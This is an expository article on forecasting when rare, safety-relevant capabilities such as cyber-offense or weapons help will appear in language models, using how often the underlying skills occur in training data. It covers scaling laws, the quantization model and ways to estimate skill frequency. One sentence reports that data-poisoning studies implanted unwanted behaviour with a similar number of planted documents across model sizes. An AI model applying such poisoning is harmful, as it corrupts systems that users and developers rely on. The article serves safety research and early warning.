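# Forecasting when rare, safety-relevant AI capabilities appear from how often their skills occur in training data

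## The forecasting problem

Capability forecasting means estimating, before an AI model is trained, what it will be able to do. Most methods extend a trend from smaller models. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) suggested starting from the training data instead. In this theory, a language model learns many separate skills, starting with those that are useful most often. If that is right, a forecaster could use a skill's frequency in the data to estimate how large a training run must be for the skill to appear, even when no existing model has it. The idea matters most for dangerous abilities that ordinary text rarely calls for, because smaller models may all score zero on them, which leaves no trend to extend.

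### Loss and scale

A language model learns by predicting text in units called tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Developers call this stage pretraining, and it runs over billions or trillions of tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as the product of pretraining followed by further training on human feedback.

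Loss measures a model's prediction error. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half, 4.6 if it was one in a hundred, and zero if the model was certain of the correct token. The aggregate loss is the average over all text. Even a perfect predictor would have some aggregate loss, because what people write next is not fully predictable. Better training can reduce only the part above that minimum, called the reducible part.

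Developers lower the loss mainly by increasing scale, which is measured by the number of parameters (N), the number of training tokens (D), and compute (C), the number of arithmetic operations in training. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) counted about six operations per parameter for each token, so C is roughly 6 × N × D. They found that loss falls as a power law in each of the three measures, over several orders of magnitude. In a power law, multiplying the input by one fixed factor always multiplies the output by another. In their fit, every doubling of the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95.

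Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained more than 400 models for a study in 2022, popularized a version with an explicit floor. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted it to data that they reconstructed from that study's plots, and obtained

loss = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

The first number is the floor. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the parameter term is 0.36, the data term is 0.35, and the loss is 2.53. Using ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens takes a hundred times the compute and lowers the loss to 2.13. The geometric mean of the probability the model assigns to the right token rises from about 8 percent to about 12 percent.

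A scaling law summarizes one family of training runs. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats scaling laws as local regularities, useful as long as the architecture, data mixture and training method stay comparable. They are also hard to fit accurately. Besiroglu and colleagues found that a fit published in 2022 was wrong, mainly because the fitting program had stopped too early. It implied that the best ratio was about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the 2022 study's other two methods and the corrected fit put it near 20. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters. They saw no law when they tried 4 training configurations per scale, and needed 256 to get an accurate one.

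A careful forecast can still extrapolate over a large range of compute. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of code outside the training set by fitting a curve to models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results from that run.

### Why single abilities are harder

An accurate forecast of a model's loss is not enough to predict what the model will be able to do. Three-digit addition in GPT-3, the family of models that OpenAI released in 2020, is a well-documented example. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 percent of the sums right. The version with 13 billion parameters got 8 percent right, and the one with 175 billion got 80 percent.

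*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, and concludes that such abilities cannot be predicted simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. Emergence here means a rise from near zero to a useful level over a small range of scale or training time. Researchers dispute how much of the suddenness comes from all-or-nothing scoring, which counts a sum with one wrong digit as a failure. But a forecaster with only the scores of models below 6 billion parameters would have had very little to extrapolate from.

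Ganguli and colleagues argue that the loss can fall smoothly while performance on addition jumps because any one task is a tiny part of everything the model predicts. Suppose a skill matters for one token in ten million, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens by 5. The aggregate loss then falls by only 0.0000005, compared with 0.4 in the worked example above. That drop would be too small to see on a plot of the loss, and thousands of such skills could appear at irregular times without visibly changing the curve's shape. Ganguli and colleagues compare this with the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than single days.

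One way to forecast a capability is to predict a model's loss and then infer the capability from that loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) build on earlier evidence that models with the same training data and the same loss have the same capabilities, whatever their size or design. But someone has to test a model at a given loss before anyone knows which capabilities come with it, and extending the relation beyond tested models often fails. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, they reviewed existing results and found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39 percent of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setting could change the trend completely.

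Some of the missing information is in the losses on individual tokens, which averaging discards. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) presents a forecasting model that uses those losses, and its error across 66 tasks was 44 percent lower than that of the curves researchers usually fit. But the model also needs task scores from early in the training run. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI predicted its pass rate on a set of coding problems, excluding the 15 hardest. The predictions were good for all but the easiest group. OpenAI's method similarly needs problems that each of the smaller models used for the forecast solves at least once in a large number of attempts, because very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate. It therefore can't forecast an ability that the smaller models never show.

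### Dangerous capabilities and two kinds of rarity

A capability is safety-relevant if a model that has it could contribute to serious harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, defines dangerous capabilities as those that increase a system's potential to cause mass harm, through routes that include weapons development, cyber-offense and AI development. AI development belongs on the list because a model that can do AI research could make every other capability appear sooner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also covers cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and adds loss of control over AI systems. Developers' safety frameworks require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of some of these capabilities, so early warning is useful in practice.

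The skills that such capabilities require may be scarce in training text. Few people have the expertise, and they have reasons to withhold the most useful details. Much laboratory skill is never written down. An attacker who publishes a working exploit may leave out the failed attempts that led to it, and AI companies keep many of their research records private. These are reasons to expect scarcity, but only a count can establish how scarce the skills are. Some of the skills will also be common. A cyber attack, for example, requires ordinary programming, which is common on the web.

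Rarity in training differs from rarity in use. A skill is rare in training if few predictions in the training data call for it, while a behaviour is rare in use if a finished model seldom produces it, however much the model knows. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study rarity in use in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They point out that developers typically test a model on hundreds to thousands of queries, while a deployed model processes billions a day. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 queries has about a 1 percent chance of appearing in a test of 1,000, but at a billion queries a day it would occur 10,000 times daily. They hold the model fixed and forecast from few queries to many, whereas a forecast from skill frequency concerns a model that may not exist yet.

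The 2023 proposal is about how rare a skill is in training data, which can differ from how rarely a model displays it. A model may almost never give a certain kind of help because its developer trained it to refuse, even though the skill was common in its pretraining data. A model may also translate reliably from a language that made up a tiny share of its training text.

### The proposal and what it requires

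Michaud and colleagues treat a model's knowledge as a collection of discrete units, which they call quanta, or more plainly, skills. A skill might be a fact, a small algorithm, or the ability to continue a numerical sequence, and a model either has it or lacks it. Some skills help with many more predictions than others, and according to the theory, well-trained models acquire the most widely useful ones first. Each acquisition is a small jump, and averaging over all the jumps produces the smooth aggregate loss. If the theory holds, the acquisition of individual skills explains both the predictable average loss and the sudden appearance of abilities.

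The paper proposes forecasting in only one sentence, near the end. Future capabilities, the authors write, "could be forecasted if one could estimate the frequency" at which the relevant skill would benefit prediction in the training corpus. They made no such forecast. They demonstrated the mechanism on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, then looked for signs of it in real language models, where the evidence was more mixed. The loss on most tokens improved at several scales, which in their terms means that most predictions draw on several skills at once. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

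The relevant frequency is a skill's effective frequency, p, which is the share of training predictions that would improve if the network had the skill. It can differ considerably from raw frequency, which is how often words, documents or examples that visibly belong to the skill occur in the data. A textbook chapter on addition raises the raw frequency of addition, although a model can predict most of its sentences without adding anything. A company's accounts may never use the word "addition", but the total at the foot of each column is hard to predict without adding.

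To turn the proposal into a usable forecast, someone would have to supply four things:

1. An estimate of the effective frequency of each skill behind the capability, including skills that no existing model has and that nobody can therefore observe in a model.
2. A rule that converts a frequency into an onset scale, meaning the amount of data, parameters or compute at which the skill appears. In the simplest version a skill needs a fixed number of uses in training, so that a skill half as frequent needs twice the data.
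3. A rule that leads from skills to the capability. Breaking into a computer network takes many skills, and the date of any one of them is of little interest. Michaud and colleagues expect a sharp rise if the relevant skills have similar frequencies and a gradual one if their frequencies are far apart.
4. An error range for the result.

The error range matters as much as the forecast, because errors in the estimated frequency grow when converted to compute. If the estimate of p is ten times too low, then under the fixed-number rule the skill appears with a tenth of the forecast data. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so if developers increase both in equal proportion, as the 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues recommends, the skill appears with a hundredth of the forecast compute. Researchers have underestimated the error range even for aggregate loss, where they had hundreds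 of training runs to fit. When Besiroglu and colleagues recomputed the uncertainty about how fast model size should grow with compute, their interval was roughly 50 times wider than the one in the 2022 study.

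## From a skill's frequency to the scale at which it is learned

The simplest way to turn a frequency into a scale is to assume that a learner knows a thing once it has seen it. Hutter (2021) worked out the consequences of this assumption in *Learning Curve Theory* to explain why the error of large networks falls as a small power of the amount of data. A model with a fixed, finite set of quantities to estimate should improve faster than that, so he assumed that the data contain an unlimited number of things to learn.

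### Learning from a single example

Each example in Hutter's model shows one feature together with its label. The features could be words, for instance, and the label could be whether the word is a noun. The learner is a lookup table: it gives the right label for any word it has met before and fails on every other word. If feature i turns up with probability p_i, the chance that it has never turned up in n examples is (1 − p_i)^n. The expected error on the next example is therefore

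expected error = sum over all i of p_i × (1 − p_i)^n

For any one feature, (1 − p)^n is close to 1 when n is far below 1/p and close to 0 when n is far above 1/p. So a feature typically enters the table after about 1/p examples, and most of the remaining error comes from features whose probability is near 1/n.

How fast the total error falls depends on how many features there are at each frequency. Word counts roughly follow Zipf's law, in which frequency falls as a power of rank. Hutter showed that if the k-th most frequent feature has a probability proportional to k^-(α+1), the error falls as n^-β, with β = α/(α+1). An α of 1 gives a β of 0.5, and an α of 0.1 gives 0.09. With m equally common features, the error instead shrinks exponentially, roughly as e^(-n/m). If frequency falls exponentially with rank, the error falls as 1/n, which is much faster than in large networks.

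The model can't precisely predict when any single feature will be learned. After 1/p examples, there is a 63 percent chance that the table contains the feature. That chance passes 5 percent at about 0.05/p examples and 95 percent at about 3/p, so the likely onset spans a nearly sixtyfold range of data even when p is known exactly. Hutter also called his model "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model", since a lookup table never generalizes from one input to a similar one, and he left out model size. He didn't know whether the relation between α and β would hold outside this model.

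### Three assumptions and a power law

Michaud and colleagues kept the frequencies and replaced the lookup table with a network of limited size that has to learn skills. To the assumptions that skills are all-or-nothing and that a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first, they added a third, that the frequencies with which predictions call on the skills follow Zipf's law:

p_k = k^-(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

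Here ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^-(α+1) over every rank k, and dividing by it makes the frequencies add up to one.

The step from these frequencies to the loss needs two simplifications: each prediction relies on at most one skill, and every skill lowers the loss on its own tokens by the same amount, from b to a. (How much a single skill really moves the loss is a separate matter.) A network with the n most frequent skills then has a loss of a wherever one of those skills applies, and b everywhere else. Its average loss is

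L_n = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

The sum in brackets is the share of predictions whose skill the network still lacks. Replacing the sum with an integral gives

L_n − a ≈ (b − a) / (α × ζ(α+1)) × n^-α

So the reducible loss is proportional to n^-α. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for loss against parameter count in Pythia, a family of language models trained on about 300 billion tokens. They excluded the largest model because it did not fit the trend. If α is 0.083, doubling the number of skills, n, multiplies the reducible loss by 0.94. If the simplifications are relaxed so that rarer skills bring larger gains, in proportion to −log p, the formula gains a slowly varying logarithmic factor but still approaches a power law.

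A power law in the loss is weak evidence for the theory, though, because other mechanisms produce one too. Barkeshli and colleagues, cited in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), observed power-law scaling on synthetic data with no explicit power-law structure, including random walks on graphs. A better test is whether networks learn particular skills in the expected order and at the expected scale.

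### The onset rules

The theory converts a skill's frequency into an onset scale in three ways, depending on which resource is in short supply.

When data are scarce, what matters is the example threshold τ, the number of uses of a skill that the training set must contain. A training set of D tokens contains about D × p uses of a skill with frequency p. Setting this equal to τ gives

D = τ / p

With τ = 1, this is close to Hutter's model. A large τ makes the onset much sharper, because large counts vary less in proportion to their size. If τ is 1,000, random variation in the count shifts the onset by about 5 percent either way.

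When the network is small, room is the constraint. Suppose that every skill takes up the same number of parameters, c. A network with N parameters then has room for N/c skills, and to reach the skill ranked k it needs

N = c × k

Because p_k is proportional to k^-(α+1), the rank k is proportional to p_k^(-1/(α+1)). The required number of parameters therefore grows a little more slowly than 1/p_k.

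When training is short, the number of steps limits what the model learns. Each step adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on a batch of examples, and the size of the adjustment depends on the gradient. A skill that matters for a share p of the predictions contributes roughly a share p of the gradient. If learning a skill takes a fixed total amount of adjustment, the number of steps needed is proportional to 1/p.

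These rules also relate the exponents of the scaling laws. Loss should fall with parameters as N^-α, and more slowly with data or training steps, where the exponent is Hutter's α/(α+1). Real language models don't fit this well. For Pythia, the parameter exponent of 0.083 implies 0.077 for training steps, but Michaud and colleagues measured between 0.037 and 0.06. The refitted law from the previous section has a parameter exponent of 0.348, which would imply a data exponent of 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.366.

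Part of the trouble may be that the rules treat data and parameters as separate limits. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks learn more efficiently in practice, so developers can trade one resource for the other. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) proposes a law in which parameters and unique data jointly limit the number of skills. Its theory determines the law only at the two extremes, where one resource is abundant, and the curve between them is a smooth interpolation.

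### A test with known frequencies

Nobody knows the true skill frequencies in ordinary text, so Michaud and colleagues set them by hand in an artificial problem called multitask sparse parity. Each input is a string of 600 ones and zeros. The first 500 digits contain a single 1, whose position determines which of 500 subtasks the network must perform. The other 100 digits are random. For each subtask, the researchers picked three of those 100 positions, and the network must output whether the number of 1s there is odd or even. Knowing only two of the three digits doesn't help, so a partial solution doesn't work.

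They set α to 0.4, so the most common subtask makes up about a third of the examples and the rarest about one in 17,000. They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons on training sets of 10,000 to 5 million examples. The smallest training set contains, on average, less than one example of the rarest subtask.

The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. They failed at each subtask below a rough threshold of data or parameters and succeeded above it. During training, the loss on a subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped. These drops came at different times, so the average loss over all 500 subtasks followed a smooth power law. The theory's mechanism can therefore work, at least where the data have been designed to suit it.

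The quantitative match was looser. The number of steps needed to learn a subtask grew as p^-0.81 rather than the predicted p^-1. A subtask a thousand times rarer than another should take 1,000 times as many steps under the rule, but the measured relation gives about 270. If a forecaster calibrates on a common skill and extrapolates to a rare one, the rare skill will arrive earlier than forecast, which is the dangerous direction for an error. The average loss also fell faster than expected, with an exponent of 0.45 in training steps against a predicted 0.29. The faster learning of rare subtasks explains only part of that gap, because using 0.81 in place of 1 raises the predicted exponent to only about 0.35.

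The data rule held up best. When α was small, the average loss fell faster with data than expected, but Michaud and colleagues traced this to stopping each run when its average test loss was lowest, before the network had learned some of the subtasks. When they also counted the subtasks learned after that point, the total grew with the size of the training set about as the theory predicts. The results for parameters were noisier. The exponent was below α when α was small and above it when α was large, and the researchers suggest that a network's size affects how well training works as well as how much the network can hold.

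A test outside language also matched the quantization model's predicted order of learning but not its sharp transitions. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, studied AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. The positions in its games follow Zipf's law, mostly because games branch, so nearly every game passes through the same few openings while late positions seldom recur. In Connect Four, the program's error in predicting the winner was smallest on the most frequent positions and rose smoothly with frequency rank, even though the frequent positions are also the hardest, judging by how long a conventional solver needs to evaluate them. The quantization model instead predicts low error up to some rank and then a jump, which moves to rarer positions as networks grow. Neumann and Gros think the error probably rises smoothly because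 board positions are not independent skills, and much the same could be said of the tokens in a text.

### Why a skill rises along an S-shaped curve

In the quantization model, sudden learning after a delay proportional to 1/p is an assumption. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derived both from a model simple enough to solve exactly. They used the sparse parity problem again and gave their model the answers in advance. For each subtask k there is a built-in function g_k, which equals the correct parity (+1 or −1) on inputs for that subtask and zero on all others. The output is

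output = a_1 b_1 g_1 + a_2 b_2 g_2 + …

The model only has to learn how strongly to apply each function. This strength is the product of two adjustable numbers, a_k and b_k, much as a signal in a two-layer network passes through two sets of weights.

Let u_k be the strength of skill k as a fraction of its correct value, so that it starts near zero and ends at one. Each input involves only one subtask, so learning one skill never disturbs another. If a_k and b_k start out equal, training changes u_k at the rate

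du_k/dT = λ × p_k × u_k × (1 − u_k)

where T is training time and λ is a constant set by the learning rate and the scale of the output. The factor u_k accounts for the slow start. While a_k is tiny, changing b_k has almost no effect on the output, so the gradient on b_k is tiny too, and the same is true the other way round. As either number grows, the other grows faster. The factor (1 − u_k) slows the rise again near the end, when there is little error left to correct. Solving the equation gives a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve:

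u_k(T) = 1 / (1 + (1/u_k(0) − 1) × e^(−λ p_k T))

Frequency and time appear here only as the product p_k × T. A skill that is ten times rarer therefore follows the same curve ten times more slowly if it starts from the same strength, so the number of steps needed to learn a skill is proportional to 1/p_k. A skill that starts at a millionth of its final strength stays below 5 percent of that strength for the first 65 percent of the time it takes to reach 95 percent. If each skill's strength were a single adjustable number instead of a product of adjustable numbers, there would be no such delay, and the skill would rise fastest at the beginning.

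Real networks have no built-in parity functions and must construct them. Nam and colleagues allowed for this by slowing the model down by a constant factor of 22, which they found by training an ordinary two-layer network on one subtask alone. They then used the same factor to predict when the same kind of network, trained on five subtasks of differing frequency with α = 0.6, would learn each of them.

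They did the same for data and for network width, again with one constant apiece taken from the single-subtask network. For data the constant was a threshold of 800 examples. A skill with d examples, where d is below 800, should reach a strength of

u = 1 − √(1 − d/800)

which is 0.29 at 400 examples and 0.5 at 600. For width, the constant was four hidden neurons per skill.

Nam and colleagues compared the predicted curves with results from networks trained at least ten times. During training, skills began to rise at about the predicted times, but took longer to finish rising because several neurons contribute to each skill and each neuron follows its own S-curve. When data was limited, the networks improved more abruptly than the formula predicts. A few examples of a rare subtask helped less than predicted, and the researchers suspect that these examples act as noise among those of more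 common subtasks. Results varied most when width was limited, since some networks used neurons for a rarer subtask before a more common one. Nam and colleagues also trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on five subtasks with α = 0.9. The time it took to reach 5 percent strength on a subtask was proportional to 1/p.

Calibrating on one skill and predicting the others worked here, but only over a short range of frequencies. The most common of the five subtasks was about 13 times as frequent as the rarest, or about 21 times in the transformer experiment. The frequencies in the experiment by Michaud and colleagues spanned a factor of 6,000, and there the 1/p rule for steps failed. It is unclear why the two experiments disagree. They used different measures of when a network had learned a subtask, and the two-layer networks in the timing experiments used different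 training algorithms. In all of these experiments, the skills were independent by construction, whereas other models let skills compete or depend on one another.

### A worked forecast and its errors

The numbers in the following forecast are illustrative, and none of them is a measurement of a real skill. Suppose that a harmful capability depends on a skill that would improve one prediction in a billion, so that p = 10^-9 per token, and that a network needs 1,000 uses to learn it. Then

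D = 1,000 / 10^-9 = 10^12

The skill should appear in models trained on about a trillion tokens. The Pythia models were trained on 300 billion tokens, which would contain about 300 uses of the skill, too few to learn it.

Forecasting the number of parameters also requires the skill's frequency rank. With α = 0.083, a skill with this frequency ranks at about 20 million, so the network needs room for 20 million skills. At 1,000 parameters per skill, that would be 20 billion parameters. The figure of 1,000 doesn't come from the theory, and someone would have to calibrate it on skills that existing models have already learned.

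Suppose the estimate of p was ten times too high and the true frequency is 10^-10. The required data rise tenfold, to 10 trillion tokens, and parameters rise by a factor of 10^(1/1.083), or about 8.4, so compute rises about 84-fold. Nam and colleagues find the same relation in their model, where the best use of a fixed amount of compute is to train a network just long enough to learn the last skill it has room for.

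| Quantity | Onset rule | Change if p is ten times lower, α = 0.083 | The same, α = 0.348 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | proportional to 1/p | 10 times | 10 times |
| Parameters | proportional to p^(-1/(α+1)) | 8.4 times | 5.5 times |
| Compute | data × parameters | 84 times | 55 times |

An error in the other direction means the skill appears at a smaller scale, by the same factors. If the forecaster knows only that p lies between 10^-10 and 10^-8, the compute at which the skill appears is uncertain by a factor of about 7,000.

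The last column of the table uses the parameter exponent from the refitted law. The choice of α moderately affects how errors propagate, but it affects estimates of what models have yet to learn much more. Skills rarer than one in a billion together account for about 24 percent of all predictions if α is 0.083, but only about half a percent if α is 0.348. The same change in α moves the example skill's rank from 20 million to about 2 million.

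A forecaster who doesn't know τ could work with ratios. If existing models acquired some skill at 10 billion tokens, and that skill is a hundred times more frequent than the one of interest, then the rarer skill should need a trillion. An error that changes both frequency estimates by the same factor would cancel. Nam and colleagues used essentially this method when they carried a constant over from one subtask to another. The method works only if both skills have the same τ.

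### Is the example threshold a constant?

There is little reason to expect every skill to need the same number of examples. In the parity experiments, every subtask required computing the parity of three digits, so all were equally hard and shared a threshold by design. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which uses the quantization model to compare network architectures, gives each task its own threshold T_k, corresponding to τ, so that a task becomes learnable when the data reach T_k/p_k tokens. A hard skill can then be learned later than an easy one that is several times rarer.

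Theory also suggests how large the differences might be. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) considers data with a nested structure, much as phrases make up clauses and clauses make up sentences. A network has to infer the rules at each level from examples. In the basic version, the error falls along an S-shaped curve with a turning point at a number of examples proportional to m^L, where L is the number of levels and m is the number of ways to write out each symbol at the level below. With m = 4, each extra level quadruples the data required, and five extra levels multiply it by about a thousand. Experiments with deep networks of a type used for images confirmed the formula. If language skills vary in depth this much, the spread in τ could matter as much as the spread in frequency.

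The threshold τ may also depend on model size. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) trained language models of several sizes to name the web page that answers a query, with the same number of exposures to every query. Larger models learned more from each exposure, regardless of how many pages there were to learn. For that kind of memorization, τ falls as models grow, so a forecast that uses τ from small models would predict too late an onset in large ones. By contrast, data-poisoning studies published in 2025 found that roughly the same number of planted documents was enough to implant an unwanted behaviour in models of very different sizes.

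For some kinds of knowledge, it isn't clear that a threshold exists. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counted how often models had encountered particular facts during pretraining and tested the models repeatedly along the way. Because there may be no single moment at which a model learns a fact, the paper measured how recall improves with the number of encounters. A forecaster can still get a threshold τ from such a curve by choosing a level of performance, say 80 percent correct, and reading off the number of encounters needed to reach it. But τ then depends on the level chosen, and a skill that works on only one attempt in ten, which can be enough to cause harm, may need far fewer examples than one that works nearly every time.

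Underestimating τ raises the required compute less than overestimating p by the same factor. If a skill needs ten times as many examples as assumed, the required data rise tenfold, but the skill's rank stays the same, and in the theory so does the number of parameters. Compute therefore rises tenfold instead of 84-fold. The two errors can compound, however, and they may well occur together for specialized expertise, because a skill that few people write about may also take many steps to carry out. A skill that is ten times rarer than assumed and also needs ten times as many examples requires a hundred times the data and about 840 times the compute.

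## Estimating how often a skill is used in training

The previous section's forecast was for a hypothetical skill that would improve one prediction in a billion. For a real skill, forecasters have to estimate that fraction. This is hard because ordinary text has no labels showing which predictions the skill would improve, so a program can't simply count them as it can count words or documents.

### What to count

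Debugging files in an obsolete format for weather-station logs is an example of a harmless skill. Each line holds a station number, a time, a temperature and a check digit, which the logger computes from the other numbers so that a later program can detect errors. When a program rejects a file, someone has to find the bad line.

Text that calls for this skill takes many forms. A forum thread may quote a rejected file, a programmer may correct the time field in a conversion script, and a Norwegian manual may include a worked example of the check digit. Some logs sit unlabelled on web servers. A search for the format's name would miss them, and it would return thousands of pages that only mention the format in a list of others.

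A single passage also draws on many skills. Suppose a forum answer reads "the last digit of line 40 should be 7". Predicting most of the sentence requires only English, but predicting the 7 requires knowing the layout and the check-digit rule and doing some arithmetic. If most tokens draw on several skills, as Michaud and colleagues suspect, the skills' frequencies add up to more than one, although their formula assumes a sum of one. For example, if predicting a token takes ten skills on average, the frequencies add up to ten.

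The estimate also depends on how finely the forecaster divides skills. The invented figures below describe a corpus of a trillion tokens in which 20,000 documents, each about 1,000 tokens long, name the format. The last column assumes that a network needs 1,000 uses of a skill to learn it.

| What the forecaster counts | Tokens in the corpus | Frequency | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens in documents that name the format | 20 million | 2 × 10^-5 | 50 million tokens |
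| Tokens that are easier to predict with the layout | 200,000 | 2 × 10^-7 | 5 billion tokens |
| Tokens that require finding a fault in this format | 2,000 | 2 × 10^-9 | 500 billion tokens |
| Tokens that require finding a fault in a file of any format | 50 million | 5 × 10^-5 | 20 million tokens |

The raw frequency in the first row is 10,000 times higher than the frequency of the skill in the third row. But the third row may be the wrong one to use. If a network learns one general method of finding faults and applies it to every format it knows, the layout is the rarer of the two things it must learn, and the ability should appear at about 5 billion tokens. If the network has to learn fault-finding separately for each format, the ability should appear at 500 billion tokens.

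Michaud and colleagues define a quantum as indivisible, but no existing test shows whether a skill is one quantum or many before any network has learned it.

The count also depends on what else the network can do. If the forum answer quotes the corrected line twice, a network that can copy earlier text will predict the second copy even if it hasn't learned the format. So p can change as a network learns other skills.

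### Counting documents and terms

Facts are the easiest knowledge to count because a fact usually connects two names. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, 2022) counted the training documents that contain both the main name in a trivia question and the name in its answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55 percent when there were around 10,000.

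People who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that rare questions are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on the questions that had originally had many relevant documents, which is good evidence that the documents caused the recall.

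The counts were rough. When the researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions, 33 percent of the documents contained enough to answer the question and another 27 percent contained something relevant. Counting only one of the two names worked less well. Those counts no longer correlated with accuracy for facts whose names appeared together in fewer than five documents. The researchers also discarded questions with no matching documents, reasoning that a zero probably meant the software had failed to recognize a name. That is sensible for trivia, but a forecaster of rare skills needs to know when a zero means the skill is actually absent from the training data.

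Arithmetic is closer to a skill than factual recall is. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on multiplication. With two solved examples in the prompt, its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher for the tenth of numbers that appeared most often in its training data than for the tenth that appeared least often. The gap was 90 points when they instead ranked problems by how often the first number appeared within a few words of the correct answer.

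Even the rare numbers in this test occurred millions of times, and most of those occurrences presumably had nothing to do with multiplication. Texts often mention 24, for example, because a day has 24 hours. So the counts predict accuracy well, but they are not estimates of p for multiplication.

The gap is also evidence about how to divide the skill. A network with a general method of multiplying should do about as well with 23 as with 24. GPT-J did not, so it seems to have learned something more like separate cases. When it converted decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, it was nearly perfect with eight examples, and the gap almost vanished. Razeghi and colleagues think the model may have found the general rule for this task, but they say they may also have counted the wrong terms. A forecaster could use such gaps to choose between the rows of the table above, but only for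 skills that some model already has.

Later studies counted what appeared in a model's training data at each stage of training. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) used OLMo, a family of models with public training data. They searched about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 names and recorded each time two of them appeared in the same training sequence, the stretch of text a model processes at once. For each of 24 kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, they tested whether a single linear transformation could turn the model's internal representation of the subject into that of the answer.

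Such a transformation worked consistently once the subject and answer for that kind of fact had occurred together about 1,000 times on average in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, and about 4,000 times in the 1-billion-parameter version, regardless of how far training had advanced. The quality of the transformation correlated more strongly with how often the subject and answer occurred together (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the answer alone (0.59). *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) also used OLMo and found that, from early in training onward, the chance of correct recall rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of a fact's frequency.

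The figure of 1,000 is not a measured value of the example threshold τ, because a model can evidently recall a fact well before the fact has this tidy internal form. The larger OLMo named the constellation of a star correctly 84 percent of the time, although each star and its constellation had occurred together only about 21 times on average. Merullo and colleagues also studied only factual relations, because these are much easier to count accurately.

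When the training corpus is private, researchers need a proxy for how often a topic appears in it. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and used the number of published works on each topic as the proxy. Across 16 models from four families, model size explained 42 percent of the variation in the quality of the references, and the number of published works explained another 18 percent.

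In their fit, ten times as many parameters help as much as about 1,600 times as many works on the topic. Under the parameter rule in the previous section, with α at 0.083, ten times as many parameters should bring within reach skills that are only about 12 times rarer. The two figures are hard to compare, partly because larger models often train on more data. Much of the difference is probably because, as Smith and colleagues point out, new papers on a topic mostly add new facts and do little to repeat the old ones. A hundredfold increase in papers may therefore make each fact only a few times more frequent.

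Raw counts may still be good enough for comparing one fact with another. If about a third of the documents matching each fact contain the answer, the overcount cancels in the ratio of two counts. It doesn't cancel for composite skills, because its size varies. In the weather-log example, the raw count is 100 times too high for the layout and 10,000 times too high for fault-finding.

### Clustering gradients

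Michaud and colleagues tried to find skills without deciding beforehand what they were. The gradient for a token gives the change in each parameter that would most quickly improve the model's prediction of that token. If two predictions rely on the same part of the network, their gradients should point in similar directions. So they computed the gradients for 10,000 tokens, compared every pair and used a standard clustering algorithm to group the similar ones.

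They used the smallest Pythia model, with 19 million parameters, and clustered only the tokens it predicted with a probability above 90 percent. Many of the clusters made sense. One contained different numbers that each continued a sequence, so the algorithm had not just grouped tokens by spelling. If each cluster is a skill, its share of the tokens estimates how often predicting text requires that skill.

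The clusters can also test the theory. Michaud and colleagues expected frequency to fall with rank along a slope of -1.08 on a logarithmic plot, based on how Pythia's loss falls with model size. They measured -1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000, with an uncertainty of 0.2 or more. This agrees with the theory, but α is the steepness of the slope minus one, so the measurement is compatible with any α from about 0.04 to 0.44.

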